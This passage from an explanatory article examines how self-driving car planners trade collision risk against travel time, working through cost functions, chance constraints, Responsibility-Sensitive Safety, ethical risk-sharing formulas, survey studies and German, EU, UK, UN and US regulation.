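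Wray and colleagues tested this on street maps of ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 mph. While the driver is alert, the planner puts travel time first, but it can add up to ten seconds to the trip to reach roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts reducing the driver's effort first. On the Boston map, the planner gave the alert driver a more direct route and the tired driver a longer one that the car could drive itself.

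They also prove that no single set of weights can always reproduce such a plan. The proof uses a problem in which the order of the two aims changes between situations, so an engineer could avoid this limit by letting the weights change too.

In the example with three routes across a town, suppose the planner ranks pedestrian risk first, with a tolerance of 0.2 deaths per 100 million trips, and time second. The ring road has the lowest pedestrian risk, at 0.9, so the planner keeps every route with a risk of 1.1 or less. It keeps the main road, at 1.0, and rejects the direct route, at 2.0. The main road takes 12 minutes and the ring road takes 40, so the car takes the main road instead of the ring road it took without the tolerance.

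This very small tolerance improves the result a lot, but it makes the car trade risk against time inconsistently. At 14 million dollars a death, 0.2 deaths per 100 million trips is worth 2.8 cents a trip. The car will accept that much extra pedestrian risk to save a single second, worth about half a cent, but will not accept any more to save an hour. The ranking also still leaves out deaths among drivers and passengers, so the car avoids the ring road only because that route is slow.

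Because the planner compares each route with the safest one, adding a route that nobody would use can change its choice. Suppose the city opens a three-hour route with a pedestrian risk of 0.75. The planner now keeps only routes with a risk of up to 0.95, which excludes the main road, so the car goes back to the ring road. If risk has a finite cost instead, adding a route that the car doesn't take never changes its choice among the others.

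### Risk limits

A risk limit is a fixed cap, so new routes don't move it. Engineers write it as a chance constraint:

$$\min_x\; J(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{collision} \mid x) \le \varepsilon$$

The planner estimates the chance of a collision for each option x, discards the options whose chance exceeds the limit ε, and chooses the remaining option with the lowest cost.

A risk limit determines how much distance the car must keep from a pedestrian. Suppose the planner's predictions of a pedestrian's sideways position have a standard deviation of 30 cm and the errors follow a bell curve. To keep the chance that the pedestrian is in the car's path below 1 in 100, the car has to stay 70 cm from the predicted position. A limit of 1 in a million requires 1.43 metres, and 1 in a billion requires 1.80 metres. A limit of zero would require an infinite margin, so a ban on any chance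 of a collision leaves the car with no permitted path. Real errors are unlikely to follow a bell curve that far out, because people trip or suddenly run, so the actual risk with a margin of 1.80 metres may be far higher than 1 in a billion.

In the three-route example, with a limit on all deaths and the quickest remaining route as the choice, the results are:

| Limit per 100 million trips | Routes within the limit | The car takes |
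|---|---|---|
| 0.1 deaths | None | No trip |
| 2.5 deaths | Main road | Main road, 12 minutes |
| 5 deaths | Main road and direct route | Direct route, 10 minutes |

The lowest limit has the same effect as a ban. The other two give sensible answers, but the car's behaviour can change abruptly at the limit. Suppose roadworks close the main road and the limit is 5. If rain raises the risk on the direct route from 3 to 4.99, the car still makes the trip, but at 5.01 it refuses. The difference between 4.99 and 5.01 is worth about a quarter of a cent if a death is valued at 14 million dollars.

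Below the cap, differences in risk don't affect the planner's choices. If one route has a risk of 4.9 per 100 million and another has a risk of 0.5 per 100 million but takes a second longer, the car chooses the first. This saves time worth half a cent but adds risk worth 62 cents. An engineer can fix this by assigning a cost to the risk that remains under the cap, but that cost then determines most of the car's decisions.

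People can also get around a cap by dividing trips. If the limit is 2.5, a passenger who wants the direct route, with its risk of 3, could book it as two trips with a risk of 1.5 each. This is the same problem as with the two streets, but here a taxi company could profit from it. Trajectory planners divide a drive much more finely. A planner that makes ten plans a second and takes on a new 1-in-a-million risk with each would have about a 3.5% chance of a collision every hour. The real figure would be lower because successive plans overlap, but we still can't infer much about the risk of a whole drive from a limit on each plan.

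A limit on each trip also doesn't stop small risks from adding up across a fleet. If each trip has a 1 in 100 million risk of a death, 100 million trips still lead to about one death. A regulator could instead allow the whole fleet one expected death a year. A company making a billion trips a year would then need an average risk of 1 in a billion per trip, and none of the three routes is that safe. A larger company would also face a stricter limit per trip than a smaller one on the same street.

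The cap also implies a price on a life, and that price varies from trip to trip. With a limit of 2.5, the car takes the main road instead of the direct route, as if a life were worth at least 83 million dollars. If the safer route on another trip with the same risks took an hour longer, the same limit would imply a price of 2.5 billion dollars. As with the two streets that were slowed by different amounts, using one price everywhere could save more lives for the same total delay.

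Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, show how the price appears in the calculation itself. They train a planner by reinforcement learning with a cap on expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the chance of each collision by its estimated severity. The training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\right]$$

Here J is the reward that a policy π earns for ordinary driving, D is its expected harm and η is the cap on that harm. The weight on harm, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier, like the threshold for an exact penalty. While harm is above the cap, training raises λ, so each unit of harm subtracts more from the reward. When harm falls below the cap, training lowers λ. The engineer chooses the cap, and training finds the λ needed to meet it.

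This cap differs from a chance constraint because it limits an average, so a planner could meet it with one very dangerous drive among many safe ones. The earlier method that Li and Okhrin take their risk formula from also limits the risk to each person. Dangerous moments are rare in the training data, so the measured harm is nearly always close to zero. Li and Okhrin therefore have the planner train more often on the moments it predicted badly.

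The ordinary reward also includes some fixed rewards and penalties. The car gains 25 points for reaching its destination, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Because these penalties are so low, much of the protection has to come from the cap. Li and Okhrin report that their method was less risky than the methods they compared it with, and drove no worse, in simulated traffic built from Waymo's recordings. The simulated car had accurate information about everyone nearby, which a real one wouldn't have.

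### Bans on careless driving

A ban on harm fails because the car can never rule harm out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop others from hitting it, and that a rule against ever being in that position would keep it in the parking lot. The paper proposes a ban that a car can always obey. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and forbids the car from causing a crash, provided other road users behave within stated limits.

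The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. For the first rule, the car has to keep at least this distance from the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

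The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is now the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within the limits, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_acc until it responds and then brakes at b_min. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

For illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a_acc is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8. The rear car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 22.2 metres while braking, and the front car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the distance between them has to be at least 17.3 metres.

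If the gap becomes too small, the car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the part of the model that covers driving along a lane.

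The rules also avoid the conflicts that make other constraints impossible to satisfy. In a single lane, each nearby vehicle only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the car can meet every limit by obeying the lowest. The model doesn't require a car to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind, because that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a provable rule because they think testing would take too long. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, and they estimate that showing a car meets it would take about 30 billion miles on the road, repeated after each software change. They use this target as a risk limit for sensing errors that the driving rules can't prevent.

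The drawback comes from the assumptions. This table uses the same values except for b_max, the hardest braking that the car expects from the one in front. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass in an hour if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumed hardest braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.3 m | 2,800 |
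| 8 | 17.3 m | 2,300 |
| 10 | 19.7 m | 2,100 |
| Unlimited | 29.4 m | 1,500 |

An engineer who assumes that drivers in front brake no harder than 8, instead of 10, lets about 200 more cars through every hour and accepts a possible crash whenever one of them brakes harder than that. This choice trades risk against delay, as a cost function does, but nobody has to write down how often drivers brake that hard or what the crashes cost. The proof holds for every row of the table, so engineers can't use it to choose between them.

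Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited braking would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they say that regulators should set the values. They also reject a reading of "careful" under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because it would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that the line the model draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

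The rule about limited visibility needs an assumption of the same kind. With the brakes assumed earlier, a car can drive at about 36 km/h if it only has to stop for people who step out from behind a parked van at least 12 metres ahead. If it has to stop for someone 3 metres ahead, it can drive at only 14 km/h. An engineer could choose the distance by calculating the cost of each speed beforehand. At 14 million dollars a death, the speed with the lowest cost past the parked cars was 30 km/h, which corresponds to a distance of about 9 metres. The car would then follow a simple rule that anyone watching from the pavement could check, and the dollar value of a death would matter only when someone wrote or revised the rule.

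## How costs divide risk between pedestrians, passengers and other drivers

In a case from Goodall, a driverless car is about to crash and can only choose which of two motorcyclists to hit. One wears a helmet and would have a 20% chance of dying, while the other has no helmet and would have a 30% chance. If the car's cost function adds up expected deaths, the car will hit the rider with the helmet, which penalises him for protecting himself.

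Assigning a lower cost to hitting a helmeted rider also gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. With these invented figures, a helmet cuts the chance of dying in a collision by a third. If such cars hit helmeted riders more than one and a half times as often as others, a rider would be safer from them without a helmet. Forced choices between two riders are far too rare to make the difference that large. But the same cost function also determines how much room the car leaves when passing between two motorcyclists on an ordinary road, and the car would drive closer to the helmeted rider every time.

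*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent in which a car could move away from a truck on one side even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other. The patent also mentions leaving more room for vulnerable road users, which could move the car the opposite way.

### Equal totals, different people

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner can choose between three paths, with these invented risks in deaths per billion passes:

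| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Midway | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Close to the oncoming car | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At 14 million dollars a death, the first two paths both have an expected cost of 14 cents, so a planner that prices every death equally can't choose between them. If it also adds a cost for unequal risks, it drives midway. A planner that counts only its passenger's risk drives close to the cyclist, who then faces twice the risk they would if the car drove midway.

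Goodall considers this a weakness of most risk management, which values every life equally but ignores who is at risk and how. He recommends a list of questions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they have a say in it, and whether the person deciding gains from exposing others. The cyclist, for example, doesn't benefit from being overtaken and has no say in how much room the car leaves.

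### A cost function with four terms for risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner designed to divide risk fairly. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates each road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm to that person.

The harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's velocity:

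$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here m is mass and u is the closing speed, which depends on the two road users' speeds and the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The planner uses separate harm curves for people inside and outside vehicles. It leaves out age and sex, and it has no information about helmets, so it would treat the two motorcyclists alike.

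Vehicle mass alone can shift harm between people. Suppose a self-driving car must hit either a 2,400 kg SUV or a 1,200 kg small car, at a closing speed of 36 km/h either way. Hitting the SUV changes the self-driving car's velocity by 22 km/h and the SUV's by 14 km/h. Hitting the small car changes the self-driving car's velocity by 16 km/h and the small car's by 20 km/h. The two changes always add up to the closing speed, so a smaller change for one vehicle means a larger change for the other. A planner that protects only its own passengers therefore hits the small car, because that changes their velocity less.

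The planner then combines four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

R is the risk to each of n road users, H is the harm, and each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk, which is used in place of total risk. J_E is the average difference between two people's risks. J_M is the worst harm anyone might suffer, and J_R reduces the weight on people responsible for the danger, to a degree r between 0 and 1.

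In the overtaking example, the average risks on the three paths are 3.33, 3.33 and 3.67, and the average differences are 4.67, 0.67 and 2.67. Weighted equally, these two terms add up to 8, 4 and 6.33, so the car drives midway.

The equality term can make the planner choose an option that is worse for someone and better for nobody. If two people have risks of 4 and 1, the average is 2.5 and the difference is 3, for a total of 5.5. Raising the second person's risk to 3 lowers the total to 4.5, although the first person is no safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The problem affects the safest person, who is often the passenger, whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests.

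Using an average also makes a pedestrian's risk count for less on a crowded street. If a pedestrian has a risk of 1 in a million and the passenger has none, the average is 0.5 in a million. With nine more pedestrians who are in no danger, it drops to 0.09 in a million. The planner still ranks paths by average risk in the same order, since it divides by the same number of people for each path, but delay now counts five and a half times as much against the same danger. A sum would avoid this problem, but Geisslinger and colleagues use an average so that the term keeps the same range however many people are nearby.

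The third term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The term compares harms without their probabilities, so a very unlikely collision can count as much as a likely one. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the term to compensate. With γ at 10, a harm of 0.6 becomes 0.006, and halving the harm divides the cost by about 1,000. But 0.006 is still far larger than risks of a few in a billion, so the choice of γ largely determines whether the other terms affect the car's decision.

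Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the reply objects that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Rawls, for example, meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and using it to choose a car's position in its lane is a considerable stretch. Conflict between the principles is less damaging, since their weights exist to settle it. But someone then has to defend the weights, and naming the principles doesn't justify the weights given to them.

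### Keeping an option available

The planner sorts trajectories into four levels before it compares their costs. Geisslinger and colleagues call the highest level valid. Below it are trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then those with a collision in the planned path, and finally those that are physically impossible. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains a trajectory. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds the maximum risk and staying behind doesn't, the car stays behind. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner can still choose one from the lower levels.

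This avoids the infeasibility that hard constraints can cause, but the cost function changes between levels. The planner weighs risk against comfort and progress when choosing among valid trajectories, but if none is valid, it considers only risk until one is. In a crowd where every path exceeds the maximum risk, the car would therefore take the least risky path, which will often mean standing still, and the planner would assign no cost to a longer wait.

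Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication of the maximum, but don't propose a number. They expect people to accept driverless cars widely only if the cars are much safer than human drivers.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignores risk. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks, because nearly all the others were close to zero.

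The ethical and selfish planners both considered risk, and both lowered it for everyone. The car's risk was similar under the two, but the ethical planner put other road users at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

The crash results gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The clearest improvement was therefore in the planner's own estimates of risk. They also didn't compare the ethical planner with one that only minimises total risk, so we can't tell whether the equality and worst-harm terms helped or whether counting risk to other people was enough.

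Li and Okhrin, who trained a planner with a cap on expected harm, used the first three of the four terms as their ethical cost. They also trained a selfish version whose cap covered only the car's own risk. In 75 recorded scenes that the planner hadn't seen in training, the average risks were:

| Cap | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical | Car's risk, selfish | Car's risk, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
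| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

A planner trained without any such cost exposed others to a risk of 0.398 and its own car to a risk of 0.082. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. The ethical car was safer for its own passengers at the two stricter caps, but slightly less safe at the loosest.

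The difference between the ethical and selfish versions is less reliable than it looks in the table. The spread across scenes was often about as large as the averages. A cap of 0.6 on a sum of three terms is also probably stricter than a cap of 0.6 on the car's risk alone, so the ethical planner may have been safer because its cap allowed less risk. When Li and Okhrin removed the part of the network that carries information from earlier moments, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one at all three caps. The gap between either version and the planner with no risk cost is much larger and more convincing.

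In one recorded scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner without a risk cost tried to squeeze past. The ethical planner, which has a risk cost, stayed behind the cyclist, although its cost function gave cyclists no extra weight.

### Risk as other people see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that planners, including that of Geisslinger and colleagues, estimate risk only from the information available to the car. This includes the car's intended path, which other road users may not know. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, its planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe even though it frightens the other driver.

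Their planner makes a second estimate of risk for each road user, based on how uncertain that person probably is about the car's next move. An "egoistic" setting minimises the car's own estimate of risk, an "altruistic" setting minimises the estimate from the other road users' perspective, and a "collective" setting minimises the average of the two. They tested all three in 683 scenes, 547 at T-junctions and the rest on merging lanes and a highway.

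The collective setting lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic one, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. The collective car covered only about 1% less distance on average at the T-junctions. When others could easily predict what it would do, it sometimes drove more assertively and merged into a narrower gap.

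The altruistic setting had the worst total. It put the car at much greater risk, often without making others much safer than the collective setting did.

Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because models of what other people expect from a car are still at an early stage. The simulated vehicles also never reacted to the car. A real driver who is startled might brake or swerve, which is a large part of why surprising people is dangerous. The simulation therefore couldn't show whether the collective setting prevents crashes. It did show that the planner can lower its own estimate of other people's risk while leaving its passengers only modestly worse off.

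### What people want when the risks are small

Surveys about unavoidable crashes suggest that passengers would reject even a modest increase in their own risk. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in 2016 that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protects them at all costs. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people's answers depended strongly on whether they took the view of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

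Krügel and Uhl asked about ordinary driving instead. In December 2021, they surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and region. Each participant saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and moved it left or right with a slider. The chance of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

People moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, even though this made a collision more likely overall. When they imagined themselves inside the car, they placed it in about the same position, accepting a higher risk to themselves to spare a larger group. Misunderstanding where the car was safest doesn't explain the result, because 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up correctly said it was the middle.

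The shifts were small, though. According to the fitted trend, increasing the fuller vehicle's occupants from one to five moved an empty car about 9 steps on a scale of 99, and a car with the participant inside about 6 or 7. A cyclist got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also made every collision fatal to everyone, so cyclists' greater vulnerability was no longer a reason to give them more room.

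In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) report a later experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and the vast majority in every country did not simply minimise the chance of an accident.

Participants lose nothing by moving a slider, so they may be less generous in a real car. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose money whenever their car crashes. Still, a planner constantly deals with small shared risks and almost never faces a forced choice, so these answers are more relevant to its cost function than answers about certain death.

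### Whether a jaywalker's risk should count for less

The fourth term in Geisslinger and colleagues' formula gives less weight to the risk to people who cause the danger. To identify them, the planner calculates the area each road user could legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a pedestrian's area, for example because she would have to cross against a red light, the planner can assign her part of the responsibility. The formula also gives slightly less weight to the risk to drivers, whatever they do, because their vehicles bring most of the danger to the road.

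They give two reasons for the term. It seems fair that people who obey the rules shouldn't suffer for other people's recklessness, and the term may discourage pedestrians from stepping out and counting on the car to stop. *How does the method change what we measure?* similarly says that common sense puts the safety of people on the pavement ahead of that of jaywalkers, but adds that researchers still need to test such views.

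The second reason is weak. Even with a 90% discount, a 1% chance of killing someone would cost 14,000 dollars, so the car would still brake. On the street with parked cars, the car would drive at 50 km/h instead of 30 only if the discount exceeded about 83%. Pedestrians would notice no difference until the discount was large enough to make the car a serious danger to anyone who made a mistake.

The car also can't tell why someone is in the road. Geisslinger and colleagues themselves contrast a careless pedestrian with one who is running for his life. A small child may not know the rules, and crossing away from a crosswalk is legal in many places. Lowering the cost of hitting people who are to blame could even reverse the helmet case, since a rider without a helmet might count as responsible for his own vulnerability and be hit instead.

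Fairness is a better reason for discounting a jaywalker's risk when protecting one person endangers another. Suppose the car can stay on the road with a 10% chance of killing a jaywalker, or swerve onto the pavement with an 8% chance of killing someone there. Swerving gives fewer expected deaths, but with a 30% discount the jaywalker's risk counts as 7%, so the car stays on the road. Many people would prefer that, but a rule against driving onto the pavement gives the same result without judging anyone. This argument also doesn't fully support the discount in the formula, which makes the jaywalker's risk count for less against the passenger's time as well.

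The formula also has a mathematical problem. Geisslinger and colleagues keep r below 1 so that the planner always gives some weight to a responsible person's risk. But their preprint averages the risks in J_B and only sums them in J_R, so that person's risk gets a weight of 1/n − r. With two road users and r at 0.6, the weight is −0.1, and the planner would count a higher risk to the jaywalker as a benefit. Dividing J_R by n as well would fix this. Geisslinger and colleagues left J_R out of their simulations because the simulated road users didn't react to the car, and Li and Okhrin also left it out, so neither study tested it.

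### Whether passengers should bear more risk

*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* presents a case for putting more of the risk on passengers, drawing on the philosophers Berkey and Kauppinen. Berkey would give a greater share of risk to those who introduce it. Kauppinen holds drivers morally responsible for the harm they cause because they choose an activity that threatens others. Pedestrians and cyclists create much less danger on the road, so a self-driving car could accept a higher risk to itself to protect them.

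The argument fits the owner of a private car better than it fits a child in the back seat, or someone who takes a driverless taxi because she can't see well enough to drive. These passengers benefit from the trip, but they didn't choose how the car drives. Another objection is practical: if people believe that a driverless car will sacrifice them, some will drive themselves, and pedestrians may then face a more dangerous driver.

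Even a modest preference for cyclists can change a decision. In the overtaking example, suppose the planner counts the cyclist's risk double. The totals for the three paths become 18, 14 and 12, so the car takes the path with the lowest total, which is close to the oncoming vehicle. Compared with the midway path, this saves three cyclists per billion passes but kills two more passengers and two more oncoming drivers. The preference was meant to shift risk to the car's passengers, but half of the added risk falls on oncoming drivers.

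The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is clear. Suppose this lowers the total risk from 10 deaths per billion passes to 1. At 14 million dollars a death, the reduction is worth 12.6 cents, the same as about 23 seconds of one passenger's time at 20 dollars an hour. If a gap is likely to appear sooner than that and nobody is waiting behind the car, it should stay behind the cyclist, and all three people will be safer.

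## Who sets the costs, and what the law forbids

The maker of a self-driving car decides how much room it leaves a cyclist and how long it waits behind one. The cyclist never agreed to these settings and most passengers don't know them, which is arguably a reason for the law to fix the important ones. Lawmakers have done so mainly for crashes that can no longer be avoided. For everyday tradeoffs between risk and delay, they mostly require careful driving and let the maker choose the numbers.

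### Germany's ranking of harms

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts people above animals and property once a dangerous situation has become unavoidable. Rule 9 forbids a car from choosing between people by traits such as age or sex. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

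Germany wrote part of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The explanatory memorandum to the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), cites rule 7. The law requires a driverless car to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If the car can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life first. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal traits.

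Both duties apply only to harm that is *unvermeidbar*, or unavoidable, so the priority of life covers little beyond the trolley case. They don't determine whether a car should pass a row of parked cars at 30 km/h or 15, because harm there is merely possible. If the priority of life covered every small risk, it would be lexical priority and the car would not drive at all.

The Act also doesn't mention the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare five. The memorandum's examples of personal traits are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. Wearing a helmet isn't among them, so a maker could argue that its car may still choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

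The German traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2022), governs everyday driving. Its first section requires people to behave so that they harm or endanger nobody, and obstruct others no more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Because only the part about obstruction is qualified, the sentence taken literally puts avoiding any danger ahead of avoiding any delay. The courts avoid this result by counting only concrete danger, such as a near miss, as endangerment. In effect they have added a threshold, though nobody has expressed it as a probability.

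### The duty to stop

Another item in section 1e comes much closer to an infinite cost. If a driverless car could continue its trip only by breaking road traffic law, it must be able to put itself into a minimal risk condition. For a planner, this makes every traffic rule a hard constraint on continuing, and the car must stop if it can't satisfy them all, however minor the breach would be and however long the queue behind it.

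The memorandum in the Bundestag bill describes an obstacle in one lane of a road with a solid centre line. Human drivers go round it one after another, checking for oncoming traffic. The government expected that driverless cars would at first be unable to do this, especially where it seemed to involve breaking a rule.

Its solution was a human "technical supervisor" outside the car. The stopped car proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene, and the supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves, the car carries it out by itself. The memorandum gives a traffic light stuck on red as another possible case. The car must refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies that would endanger anyone.

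The traffic rule therefore works as a soft constraint that only a person can relax, and the car has to wait for that person's answer. One supervisor may look after several cars. Suppose each car in a fleet of 200 needs two releases a day, and each release takes a supervisor two minutes. That comes to more than 13 hours of work a day. When many requests arrive at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, how long the cars block the road depends on how many supervisors the operator has budgeted for.

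Parliament made the definition of the minimal risk condition more specific before passing the law. The bill had mentioned only the safety of other road users and third parties. The changes in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) added the passengers and required the car to stop at the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The aim is the greatest possible safety, with appropriate regard for the traffic situation. That last phrase might let a court consider the people stuck behind the car, but the duty to stop did not change.

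Once a self-driving car has stopped, German rules require its removal from the road without delay, according to Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's trade association. Bitkom wants the authorities to interpret this duty practically, in line with the rules for ordinary cars.

In a sudden emergency, however, the car should handle brief disturbances by itself under the memorandum, and German law generally excuses a minor offence committed to avert a much greater danger. It is therefore probably legal for the car to cross a solid line to avoid a fallen crate, but probably not to cross it to pass a delivery van without asking.

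### Rules elsewhere

Other lawmakers have relied less on rankings. Some set an acceptable level of risk, and others compare the car with a good human driver.

| Rules | What they set | Whether blocking traffic counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | A ranking for unavoidable harm, and a duty to stop before breaking traffic law | Only if the car could lawfully have avoided it |
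| EU expert group, 2020 | Advice on reducing harm and sharing risk fairly | No separate test |
| EU approval rules, 2022 | Limits on how a car may rank people, and an indicative risk level | Yes, in general terms |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A standard of conduct | Potentially, as a traffic offence |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A standard of conduct, backed by the maker's safety case | Yes, in general terms |
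| US federal rules | No general standard for how the car drives | No |
| Californian rules | A standard of conduct, based on the state's traffic code | Yes, unless safety or the law requires the stop |

The EU expert group made 20 non-binding recommendations, which *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) describes briefly. The first is that self-driving vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving. The group also wanted careful thought about when a car might be allowed to break a traffic rule.

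The EU's approval rules of 2022 are binding. They repeat the German ban on weighing personal traits, and add that a car may not put its occupants' lives ahead of the lives of people outside it. They also suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. If a death is valued at 14 million dollars, a car that just met this limit would impose an expected cost of 1.40 dollars an hour in deaths. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is 100 times stricter. Because the EU limit is an average, a car could meet it while driving too fast past schools if it drove very safely everywhere else. For now, the EU approves driverless cars only in series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

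Britain's Act requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. A careful and competent driver also keeps moving when it is safe, and British driving examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation. If the final principles treat undue hesitation as a fault too, the standard could count against a car that stops too readily.

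The UN regulation, whose text a UN working party agreed in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Makers have to argue in a safety case that their system is free of unreasonable risk, and the system should adapt to the traffic around it, for example by not disrupting its flow. The regulation therefore covers both safety and delay, but it doesn't specify how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

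In the United States, the federal regulator can force a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes. Those reports don't include incidents where a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

California's rules for driverless cars require makers to certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law, except where breaking it makes someone safer. The state's traffic code also forbids stops that block the normal movement of traffic, unless safe operation or the law requires them. A company can claim that exception for almost any stop by a cautious planner, because the planner stopped when it calculated a risk. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency services can also order a fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes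 to direct its cars to leave, which is one of the few numerical limits lawmakers have set on obstruction.

### Breaking a traffic rule only to avoid a collision

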